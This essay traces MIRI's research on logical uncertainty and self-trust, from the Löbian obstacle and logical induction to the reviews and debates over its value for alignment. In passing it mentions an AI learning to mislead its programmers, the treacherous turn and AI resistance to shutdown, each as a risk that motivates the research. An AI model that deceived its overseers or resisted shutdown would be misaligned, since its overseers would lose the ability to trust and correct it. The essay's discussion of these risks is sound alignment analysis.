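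Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, explains the idea with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the reader gives it 29%, it is true, and a reader who knows their own probabilities exactly should then be certain of it. If they give it 30% or more, it is false, and they should give it zero. No answer is stable. The draft therefore requires slightly less self-knowledge:

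if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

In words, if the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it lies in that range. The agent can therefore know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. It can assign the sentence a probability of exactly 30%, be certain that this probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%, and think there is a 30% chance that it is slightly below 30%.

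The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some such P exists, but gives no way to compute it. P is also coherent, which no reasoner with a finite computer could be. Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle would not be resolved until someone had a computable version and had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post found that the principle also doesn't guarantee sensible decisions. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P("G") is less than 0.1, and let P(G) be 0.1. An agent can take $5, or take a box that contains $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. The box's expected value is 0.9 × $10 = $9. But the principle allows an agent that is sure it will take the $5 to believe that G would probably be true if it took the box. The box then looks worth less than $5, so the agent takes the $5, as it was sure it would. Logical counterfactuals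 are again the problem, because the agent's beliefs about what would follow from an action it is certain not to take can be almost anything.

In 2014 Fallenstein showed that the system procrastinates in almost the same way as the proof-based agents. Whether it overcame the Löbian obstacle was still unknown when *Vingean Reflection* was written. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that many Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics "in a straightforward way". They inferred that a theory of logical uncertainty would also have to handle reasoning about successors, and that proof-based models could help show what such a theory needs.

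### Would a real system ever act on proofs alone?

MIRI's *New report*, which introduces a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares defend using proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. A proof can establish that a program will always behave in a certain way without anyone running it, and existing accounts of logical uncertainty offered nothing comparable.

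Fallenstein and Soares had also argued that a self-improving AI would use some form of logic whenever it needed very high confidence in a property of its successor's code. People already do this for software such as autopilots. An AI that makes a billion changes to itself, and wants a 99% chance that none of them corrupts its goals, can tolerate an average risk of only about one in 100 billion per change. Ordinary good judgment is far less reliable than that. But a proof relies on a description of the world, and the agent has no proof that its description is right.

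It was hard to determine how far the results should generalise. An internal reviewer at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, thought MIRI believed that whatever obstructs proofs will also obstruct practical methods of robust reasoning. MIRI replied that this did not quite capture its view.

Ahrenbach shows that the obstacle extends beyond mathematical proof. In the most widely used logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows what it knows. If the agent can also entertain self-referential sentences, Löb's argument applies and the agent "knows" every sentence, including the false ones. Uncertainty might help, because Löb's argument needs a reasoner that can follow a chain of implications without losing any confidence. Someone who is 90% sure of A, and 90% sure that A implies B, may be only 80% sure of B. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with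 pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although a positive result about such agents came only in 2025.

There is therefore much better evidence that procrastination carries over to agents that use probabilities than that the Löbian obstacle does. Such an agent may easily trust its successors, and Fallenstein's result shows that it can trust them too much. But that result came from a single system that no computer could run, and in 2015 nobody had a satisfactory computable theory of logical uncertainty on which to repeat the test.

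## 2014–2016: The case for a theory, and logical induction as a first answer

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of logical uncertainty for more reasons than trusting a successor. In their 2014 research agenda, they argued more broadly that people cannot have justified confidence in a smarter-than-human system until they know what makes reasoning about unfinished computations good. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues, also at MIRI, proposed a standard for such reasoning and an algorithm that meets it. They called their work a partial solution, and it addressed some of the four arguments for a theory much more fully than others.

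### The argument in steps

The agenda spreads its argument over several sections. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. A smarter-than-human system will act in situations that its designers never tested or imagined, and its mistakes there could be catastrophic.
2. Good test results, even with a strong intuition that they will carry over, do not justify confidence about such situations.
3. Justified confidence requires a precise statement of the problem the system has to solve, and an explanation of why this system should solve it.
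4. Almost all of the system's reasoning will be logically uncertain.
5. So a precise statement of its problem must include a standard for good reasoning under logical uncertainty.
6. No satisfactory standard exists, and ordinary AI research may not produce one before someone builds such a system.
7. So people who want the system to be safe should start work on a standard now.

Soares and Fallenstein followed the agenda with *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, a report on this topic alone, which MIRI released in 2015. In the abstract, they give the same reason for wanting a theory: highly reliable artificial reasoners will need one.

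To show how a system can surprise its designers, the agenda cites an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. An evolutionary algorithm had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein note that the algorithm would never have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the parts that seemed relevant. The example also somewhat supports the demand for a precise problem statement, because the radio did produce an oscillating signal and the task did not require the circuit to work in a room without computers.

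### What Shannon knew about chess and Poe did not

The agenda's main support for step 3 is its comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that toured Europe and America. Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In a calculation, each step follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. In chess, no particular move follows from the position on the board, and even if one's own move did, the opponent's reply would not. Poe concluded that no mere machine could play chess. (He was right that the Turk was a fraud, since it had a person inside.)

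In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could, in principle, play perfect chess. It would list every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, mark each final position as won, drawn or lost, and work backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move available. These mechanical steps determine a best move from any position, even if no machine could finish them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give general intelligence the kind of foundation that Shannon gave computer chess.

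The history shows how badly an intelligent person can misjudge a problem without the right concepts, but it is weaker evidence that we need those concepts to be confident in a machine. Someone who has never heard of a game tree can reasonably trust a chess program that has beaten every strong player it has played, because its next game will be much like its earlier ones. A good record gives less reason for trust when an AI's most important decisions will be unlike anything in its tests. So the analogy supports step 3 only for someone who already accepts the first two steps.

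### Why this problem and not another

Soares and Fallenstein picked problems that they considered tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment and unsafe to hand over to machines. A problem is tractable if people can make progress on it before anyone has designed a smarter-than-human system. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because many computer scientists were already working on it.

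Soares and Fallenstein didn't want to leave the work to AI because people can't safely delegate a task they don't yet understand. Someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference could ask a clever machine for better and better approximations to it. Before anyone had developed probability theory, they would have had to ask for something like "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and it would have been hard to tell whether the machine had answered the right question. In 2014, the two thought people were still in that position with logical uncertainty. Computer vision is different because a capable automated engineer could improve it without posing the same risk.

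Logical uncertainty also mattered to them because three of the other five topics on their agenda depended on it. The first was how an agent should learn about a world it is part of, which they called "inherently" a problem of logical uncertainty. The second was decision theory, where they thought a satisfactory account of counterfactuals would need a theory of logical uncertainty. The third was how an agent should judge more capable successors. An agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would do that well too, but they wanted to study the case separately because so much depends on it. The agenda makes no such connection for the remaining two topics, how to build agents that accept correction and how to specify what they should value, so an agent could reason flawlessly about every computation and still pursue a terrible goal.

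### Which steps carry the weight

Step 4, that nearly all of a capable agent's reasoning is logically uncertain, is the easiest to accept. An agent faces logical uncertainty whenever it thinks through a plan, predicts what a piece of software will do or works out what an observation implies. But this alone doesn't show that alignment needs a theory of logical uncertainty. Nearly all of a capable agent's reasoning also uses memory, and nobody infers that alignment needs a theory of memory. Logical uncertainty is different because the existing theory of ideal reasoning fails when the reasoner is logically uncertain. Probability theory, game theory and Bayesian networks all assume a logically omniscient reasoner, so engineers who used them to judge a real system would be holding it to a standard that no real system could meet.

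Much more depends on step 3, and a theory of logical uncertainty supplies only part of what that step requires. A team with a perfect standard could still have no idea whether a given neural network meets it. Soares and Fallenstein reply that without the standard, the team could not even pose that question properly and would have to judge the system by intuition.

Step 6 needs defending too, because any AI company would seem to want a theory of good reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein concede that some people see logical uncertainty as general AI research, and that progress on it might make intelligent systems easier to build. They answer that alignment needs the theory but capability doesn't, because poorly understood heuristics might be enough to produce a superintelligence, but it would be unlikely to be aligned. The whole case depends on this difference, which comes from step 1. If a system's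 unexplained abilities could fail in a new situation, and one failure could be a catastrophe, its builders need to know in advance why it reasons well. Someone who expects failures to be small enough to notice and repair has much less reason to want the theory.

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant. Outside reviewers soon pressed them on this, but by then MIRI's researchers had made progress on the mathematics.

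### Two halves of the problem

Suppose a program has to sort a data set with either quicksort or mergesort, and knows that quicksort is usually faster. It could run both to find out which is faster on this data, but by then choosing the faster one would no longer save time. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* uses this example to raise the question of what makes a probability reasonable when the reasoner could compute the answer but hasn't.

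The post reports progress on two requirements. A reasoner should respect logical relationships between claims before it can tell whether the claims are true. For example, it should recognize that a program can't produce two incompatible outputs. It should also learn from frequencies, as people do when they price the pi ticket at ten cents. Two papers led by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant each gave an algorithm for a different requirement. The methods had little in common, and neither seemed to help with the other requirement. According to MIRI, the remaining problem was to find one algorithm that satisfied both.

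### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction treats beliefs as prices. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a share in each mathematical sentence, worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A separate process slowly but reliably produces proofs.

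A trader is a strategy for betting against the reasoner. It specifies what to buy and sell each day, based on past and present prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Many of its bets will still be open on any given day, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that fits the theorems proved so far. (The agenda had already suggested that a limited reasoner might treat such an assignment as possible until it finds a contradiction.) A trader exploits the market if, under these assignments, the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

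Suppose that every day the market offers shares, always at 50 cents, in a new sentence of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", about a digit too distant for anyone to compute in time. A trader sells one share each day. Nine times in ten the digit is not a 7, and the trader keeps the 50 cents. One time in ten it is a 7, and the trader pays out a dollar and so loses 50 cents. On average the trader earns 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40 cents a share.

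It has to limit its risk, however. If it sold a share every day, its open bets could pile up, and as far as anyone had proved, all the digits might be 7s, so its possible losses would have no limit. It therefore waits until the proof process has settled one digit before it bets on another, and never has more than 50 cents at stake. An early run of 7s might put it behind, but if a tenth of the digits it bets on are 7s in the long run, its winnings grow without limit while its losses stay bounded. A market that kept the price at 50 cents would therefore not be a logical inductor. If no efficient strategy can pick out digits that are more or less likely than the rest to be 7s, a logical inductor's prices for these sentences must approach 10 cents.

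Other traders enforce logical relationships without knowing anything about the subject. If the market charges 70 cents for "the program outputs an odd number" and 50 cents for "the program outputs an even number", a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. The trader will have to pay out $1 on at most one of them, so it makes at least 20 cents whatever the program does.

On day n, the algorithm that sets the prices combines the first n strategies from a list of all efficient traders. It limits what each can lose and gives less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, however the sentences turn out. Over all days, the combined trader therefore gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. If any trader on the list could win without limit, the combined trader would too, so none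 of them can.

Suitable prices always exist because traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change. If they could switch abruptly, no price would be safe for a sentence such as "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". A trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at any price from 50 cents up, when it is false. If the trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, there is some price in between at which it does neither.

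Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that they or earlier writers wanted in a logically uncertain reasoner. They designed their method to have two of these properties, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow, including calibration and sensible beliefs about frequencies. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning, much as the Dutch book argument once seemed to show about coherence.

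### Guarantees without a date

A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 were set to zero, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one day's mistakes. The same is true for any finite number of days. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoner's beliefs will be good on the day someone needs them.

The price of any provable sentence eventually approaches a dollar, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can give a deadline for every sentence. Suppose a program could calculate the day by which a provable sentence's price would come within any chosen margin of a dollar. Another program could then determine whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price after the deadline for smaller and smaller margins. If the price were ever outside the margin after its deadline, there could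 be no proof. But no program can determine provability for all sentences, for much the same reason that none can tell in general which programs will eventually halt.

The algorithm is also very slow. It finds its prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". The exact running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, which the definition leaves open. They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs hypotheses as AIXI does. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that engineers could more easily make a practical system reliable if they could relate its shortcuts to an ideal algorithm known to behave well.

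Shannon's tree was just as impractical, so that alone does not spoil the analogy with chess. But the tree determines the best moves in the current position, so a chess program's choice can be compared with them, whereas the logical induction criterion sets no such target for any single belief. A system could violate the criterion in every decision for a thousand years and still satisfy it in the long run. It answers step 5 with a standard for a reasoner's whole infinite future, but the agenda's argument was about trusting a particular machine with decisions it might get only one chance to make.

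### What it supplied for each argument

Logical induction made the most progress on the problem of trusting later versions of oneself. Because of the Löbian obstacle, a proof-based agent cannot prove its own theory consistent. A logical inductor that works with Peano arithmetic instead learns from experience to be almost certain that the theory contains no contradiction below a given length, and that length can grow with time as fast as any computable function. It never becomes certain that there is no contradiction of any length. It also learns to trust its future beliefs. Its probability for a sentence, given that it will later assign that sentence more than 95%, is about 95% or more, even if its current probability for the sentence is low. This fails when the sentence is a paradox about those beliefs.

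A logical inductor can also learn to trust other sources. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to believe Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of the earlier ones. If an efficient procedure produces an endless series of provable claims, the inductor will learn to believe each new one long before it is proved. An agent with a more capable successor would need something similar, since it can't check the successor's conclusions in time. But a much more capable successor might use methods that take too much computation to count as efficient, and the theorem doesn't establish how long a record of true claims is enough. The theorem about future beliefs covers the same market on a later day, but not a redesigned agent or the actions an agent would take based on its beliefs.

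An embedded agent has to predict its own thoughts and actions, and here too the results are encouraging. A logical inductor can hold beliefs about what any program will output, including the program that computes its own prices. If its price for a sentence today is between 60 and 70 cents, it learns to be nearly certain of this. For the sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%", its price settles so close to 30% that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below. The 2013 draft by Christiano and his co-authors had proved only that suitable probabilities exist, whereas the logical induction algorithm computes them. Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor could in principle run on a computer inside the world it reasons about. But it needs more computing power every day, and a real embedded agent has limited hardware.

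The logical induction criterion barely constrains what an agent believes before doing any calculation. It allows any prices at all on the first day, or for the first million days. For a sentence φ that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, it does require that the price never settle below C × 2^(−κ(φ)), where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant. Simpler sentences therefore have a higher minimum price, much as simpler programs get more weight in AIXI's prior. This bound doesn't help with the digit on the pi ticket, which a long enough calculation would determine. What an agent should initially believe about such questions became a separate line of research.

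Decisions that depend on unknown mathematics need more than probabilities. A logical inductor that had learned the pattern would price the pi ticket at about ten cents, and an agent could then calculate expected utilities as usual. But the algorithm cannot choose which questions to work on, and a user cannot direct it to concentrate on, say, Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. So it does not solve Savage's problem of when a calculation is worth the effort, although Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a decision-making program might one day consult a logical inductor about which questions to pursue.

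Logical counterfactuals are a harder problem. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false could have answered that non-modular elliptic curves would exist. After Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, the strictly logical answer was that everything would follow, including 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues thought that a logical inductor would probably give informative answers like the first while a question was open, but they could not guarantee it. Once the inductor is certain that a sentence is false, their definition of conditional probability gives every other sentence a probability of 1 given that sentence.

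This matters when an agent considers outputs that its program will not give. Suppose a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself has become certain that it will defect. If it took its counterfactuals from these conditional probabilities, it would be certain that if it had cooperated, the copy would have cooperated, and also certain that the copy would have defected in that same case.

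## 2016–2020: The first objections and the replies to them

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI but could not tell how good MIRI's research was. Few people understood both the mathematics and the reasons for doing it, so Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had experts review them. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, and the other was a way for theorem-proving software to reason about its own proofs.

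Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It likened the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date.

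MIRI had expected lukewarm reviews. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) published the forecasts he had made before the reviews. For one paper, he gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer's verdict would be "meh", and 20% each to "good" and "bad". MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, the reviews are weak evidence about whether it had made progress, but their specific objections still need answers.

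### What the reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes reviews of the two papers that came just before logical induction, one on respecting logical relationships and one on learning from frequencies. Several reviewers disliked guarantees that hold only in the limit. One noted that a person who needs a probability soon has no assurance that the algorithm's current answer is close to its final one. An internal reviewer added that a system could meet the first paper's standard and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The same reviewer said that a system that missed many patterns could be perfectly safe if it was well calibrated.

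This reviewer preferred research on systems that people use. Q-learning, a common way to train a system by reward, tends to overestimate future reward. Researchers had found a variant, double Q-learning, that corrects this and improved the performance of modern systems. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI.

A reviewer of the second paper found it "intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a lack of it. A reviewer of the first paper complained that its algorithm, which searches through all proofs, would become unmanageably slow before it gave reasonable probabilities. Soares replied to the complaint about speed that MIRI was starting from ideals that no computer could run, such as Solomonoff's, and working towards practical algorithms, so even an extremely slow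 algorithm was progress. That is a fair defence of the papers as first steps, but it does not address the objection to guarantees that hold only in the limit, which also applies to logical induction.

One advisor also gave an argument for the research that MIRI had not made in its papers. If a learner considers only a narrow range of hypotheses, all of them may be false, and its errors are then very hard to reason about. A wider range, such as all programs up to some enormous length, may include the true hypothesis, but the learner can no longer compute what each hypothesis predicts. Its remaining errors come partly from this lack of computation, and a theory of logical uncertainty might bound that part. The advisor doubted that even a very wide range would reliably include the truth, and preferred to build systems that can tolerate a wrong model.

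Logical induction changed Open Philanthropy's funding of MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed it very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because of this review and partly because it had by then funded other groups, so a large grant would no longer look like a special endorsement. It remained sceptical that the research was valuable, but was more confident than before that there was a real chance it was extremely valuable. In 2019 it granted another $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019).

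### Would heuristic reasoners have the same problems?

The reviewers also doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter to real AI. One expected capable agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it was useful. Another thought an agent could judge its own reliability from its track record, as people do, and would then have no trouble trusting itself. This reviewer predicted that builders would end up with systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question".

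The same reviewer had said MIRI believed that whatever obstructs proofs will also obstruct practical reasoning. Soares replied that the AI he had in mind need not be any more like a theorem prover than a person is. MIRI used logic because it was the best-developed language for claims like "this program outputs 7". He also agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the Löbian obstacle.

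But he did not accept that heuristics solve the problem. He argued that a heuristic will probably fail if it approximates a method that fails, and that self-reference also causes trouble outside logic. The procrastination paradox supports his argument, since Fallenstein had reproduced it in a system that used probabilities.

Soares thought most of the disagreement came from two other questions. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first. The advisors' strong consensus was that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The leading systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, so his hope about basic research has not been borne out. That leaves open whether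 a smarter-than-human system can be aligned without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and arguably makes the question more urgent.

### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the part of its work that includes logical uncertainty, decision theory and reasoning about successors. After more than 100 hours of attempts with colleagues to write down a detailed case for it, he settled on a simple one:

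1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. If designers have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes could make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. So designers need to understand deeply what they are doing, and should start with such a description.

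Soares thought this a decent summary but reworded the third step. He worried about choices that look small early on but make a system very hard to align later. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that read or write past the end of the text have been a major source of security holes ever since.

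Dewey agreed with much of this. He found AIXI and causal decision theory unsatisfying, and thought people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of it that gave them confidence. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide one. He understood MIRI to be looking for axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning, and he knew of no case where such axioms had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. For example, someone could in principle describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but they might learn nothing from that description about how the network works or when it will fail.

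Soares pointed out that machine learning researchers use probability theory to justify their methods, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. Probability theory shows that a general theory of reasoning can help engineers, but it mostly helps them with parts of a system, and MIRI's argument requires confidence in the whole system.

Dewey also thought that good basic science would have attracted more support from AI researchers. He considered whether poor communication explained the lack of support, since MIRI's decision theory had also won few advocates among philosophers, even though he thought it a very significant advance. But he based that opinion mainly on the judgment of a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously. He had no comparable grounds for confidence in MIRI's research as a whole, so he still counted AI researchers'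 lack of interest against the research. He gave a mature version of it about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they had little other alignment research to draw on.

### Learning to reason from people

Dewey thought some other alignment research was more promising. He drew mainly on Christiano, who proposed training AI systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. People already handle logical uncertainty tolerably well, using valid arguments where they have them and rules of thumb and sanity checks otherwise. If a system learned these habits, its designers would not need to work out a theory of logical uncertainty first. If people endorsed each step of its reasoning, it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of such steps. It might also learn to notice unfamiliar situations and consult its operators before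 acting.

Christiano argued that the learning would not have to be perfect. An AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. If it starts out roughly right, it will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which will correct its remaining mistakes. He compared the target to a massive crater, where anything that lands inside ends up in the same place.

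Christiano had also questioned whether self-improvement needs a theory of its own. An AI that already does what its operators want can treat designing its successor as another difficult task, and take as much care as they would. At least one of the reviewers explicitly agreed with him. However, Christiano had also co-written the 2013 draft on probabilistic logic, and Open Philanthropy described him as tending to be the most optimistic of its advisors about MIRI's work.

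Because of this alternative, Dewey lowered his 20% to about 10%. He still wanted MIRI to continue at about the same size, because few others would do the work and it might be more important than it looked. He named logical uncertainty as one part that might be needed, if learned reasoning proved unreliable without it.

The proposal's weak point is that it relies on people to approve or reject the system's steps, and a much more capable system will take steps they cannot follow. Dewey conceded that learned rules of reasoning might make it significantly harder to align a system much more powerful than a human, and that researchers had done very little work on this question.

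Much of his assessment consisted of predictions. He expected learning from people to apply to early advanced AI, and from 2022 researchers could check how well language models trained on human text judge unproved claims. He also expected that if a lack of theory was dangerous, some failures would probably come early enough for researchers to learn from them. He made an exception for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, a failure that appears only once a system is very capable, so good behaviour in weaker systems cannot rule it out.

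### Calculus and the Moon

Dewey asked Soares which failures the research was supposed to prevent. Soares answered that MIRI had predictable kinds of failure in mind, such as a system that learns to mislead its programmers, but that open problems usually didn't match failures one to one. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because designers who understand how a system reasons can better deal with many different failures.

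MIRI had addressed this question before in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, which compares MIRI's work to planning a Moon landing. The paper imagines a sceptic asking what specific accident a rocket would have if nobody developed calculus, such as the pilot failing to add up tiny vectors fast enough. But without calculus, people could hardly plan the route at all.

In 2018, Yudkowsky turned the comparison into a dialogue set in a world that has rockets but has not discovered Newton's mechanics. One character studies how fast a cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Another objects that nobody plans to travel to the Moon by cannonball. The first replies that nobody knows where to point a rocket even when there is no weather, so engineering for the weather cannot be enough.

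The dialogue explains well why someone might study an algorithm too slow to run. But a reader complained that the choice of rockets unfairly favoured MIRI, and the complaint has some merit. Gravity acts on every rocket in the same way, whatever its design, but Dewey had doubted whether a theory of ideal reasoning applies in the same way to a trained neural network.

### Removing confusion

Yudkowsky had given a more modest defence in an email that was written before the 2016 reviews and that Soares published with his comments. He said that progress in AI safety mainly looks like greater conceptual clarity. For example, people start by joking that it might be dangerous to be the one holding an AI's off switch, and later see a specific open problem, which is how to design an AI that has no reason to resist or encourage its own shutdown. The first proposed solution failed completely, but anyone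 who has understood it knows not to build a powerful system before fixing its flaws. Yudkowsky expected the techniques that eventually work to have simple cores that could be explained in about three paragraphs, and he expected the complicated mathematics around them not to carry over to real AI. MIRI later called this kind of work "deconfusion".

*My take on agent foundations* (2018) treats the idea of an AI with a "logical induction module" as a misconception. It reads MIRI's agenda as an attempt to specify "metaphilosophical competence", which roughly means good judgment about how to reason, including about philosophy. On this reading, it is no objection that nobody will ever run the logical induction algorithm, because the algorithm matters mainly for showing that the logical induction criterion can be met. The criterion defines what it means to avoid getting stuck forever in an "epistemic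 pit", since a permanent error is a pattern that some trader could exploit without limit. A neural network might meet the criterion while looking nothing like the algorithm.

One commenter objected to the term, because solving every problem on MIRI's agenda would still not produce an AI that was good at philosophy. Another said that the point was to stop developers from "flying blind", not to verify formally that a system meets the criterion. The more modest aim is easier to defend, but success is harder to recognise, because no experiment on a later AI system could easily show that its designers would have been less confused if they had known about logical induction.

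### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, then a sceptic of MIRI's approach, gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum exactly and prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness.

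Of the ideas that he said come naturally to a realist, the one directly about logical uncertainty is that the evidence for a claim determines an objective degree of belief in it, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. If so, ten cents is the correct price for the pi ticket, not just a reasonable one. Logical induction supports this idea only weakly, because two logical inductors are guaranteed to agree on ten cents only in the long run.

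Some readers thought Ngo had picked a poor example, since biologists have good mathematical theories of evolution even though fitness is hard to measure. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, agreed with Ngo that rationality was closer to fitness, but denied that this counted against MIRI's research. He compared MIRI to someone urging biologists to discover evolution, and its critics to people replying that biologists did not need to know about it. He worked on the foundations because making AI safe seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused about what intelligence and agency are.

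Ngo then restated his worry that MIRI was studying reasoning in the limit of unbounded intelligence, where some concepts stop making sense. Nobody can say what perfect fitness would be, he argued, and perfect rationality might be no better defined. Demski partly agreed but thought logical induction was a poor target for this criticism, because it describes how a limited reasoner improves rather than an ideal that reasoners approach. Years later Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now held a view very close to the one he had criticised.

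### Can anyone build on an inexact theory?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, tried to explain why exactness should matter. Engineers make complicated things by stacking abstractions. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about circuits. A search engine depends on many such layers, and it works only because each is extremely reliable. An inexact theory can still guide decisions about the things it directly describes. The theory of evolution, for example, gives doctors a reason not to overuse antibiotics. But an inexact theory's errors multiply when people build further layers on top of it. Shah thought MIRI's theories would always be inexact and were at least two steps away from a finished AI, because they would have to improve machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe system.

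Daniel Filan, who expected a theory of limited reasoning about as neat as electromagnetism, replied that people do build on inexact theories. Political theories of liberty shaped the United States government, and management advice makes companies more productive. A theory can also allow for its own errors, just as computers keep working when some of their transistors fail. Shah answered that allowing for errors requires knowing how large they might be, and that existing theories of deep learning rarely gave useful limits on their size.

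Demski proposed instead that people could become confident in a system through the kind of argument used in computer security, which relies on a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true and doesn't need to predict everything an attacker will do. Shah replied that those assumptions would have to be about the system actually built, and that an inexact theory of rationality would not justify much confidence in them. He conceded that even inexact understanding helps when people must get something right the first time, because they cannot learn from experiment, but he was still not convinced that MIRI's strategy was right in that case. His concession relates to the first step of MIRI's 2014 argument, that one failure could be irreversible.

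By 2020 the participants could not agree on what they disagreed about, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, Rice (posting as riceissa, 2020) tried to separate the possible cases for MIRI's research. In one, even an inexact theory would remove enough confusion to help. In another, researchers would find an exact theory and use it to build an AI they understood from the ground up. In a third, more ambitious case, they would find an exact theory that could predict the behaviour of any agent, including a neural network that nobody understood. Each case also assumed that work on aligning machine learning systems directly was not promising enough. Rice believed that MIRI's researchers mostly had the first two in mind, while some critics were attacking the third. Rice later developed this breakdown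 into a paper with David Manheim, which set out four central arguments (Rice and Manheim, 2022).

Manheim thought the discussion had misunderstood exactness. Economists keep using a model of perfectly rational people, which they know is wrong, because they can partly say how wrong it is. More realistic psychological models are often harder to build on because nobody can work out how their errors add up across a whole economy. By this test, logical induction's lack of any deadline for becoming accurate is a more serious problem than its slowness, because engineers cannot tell how wrong its prices are on a given day.

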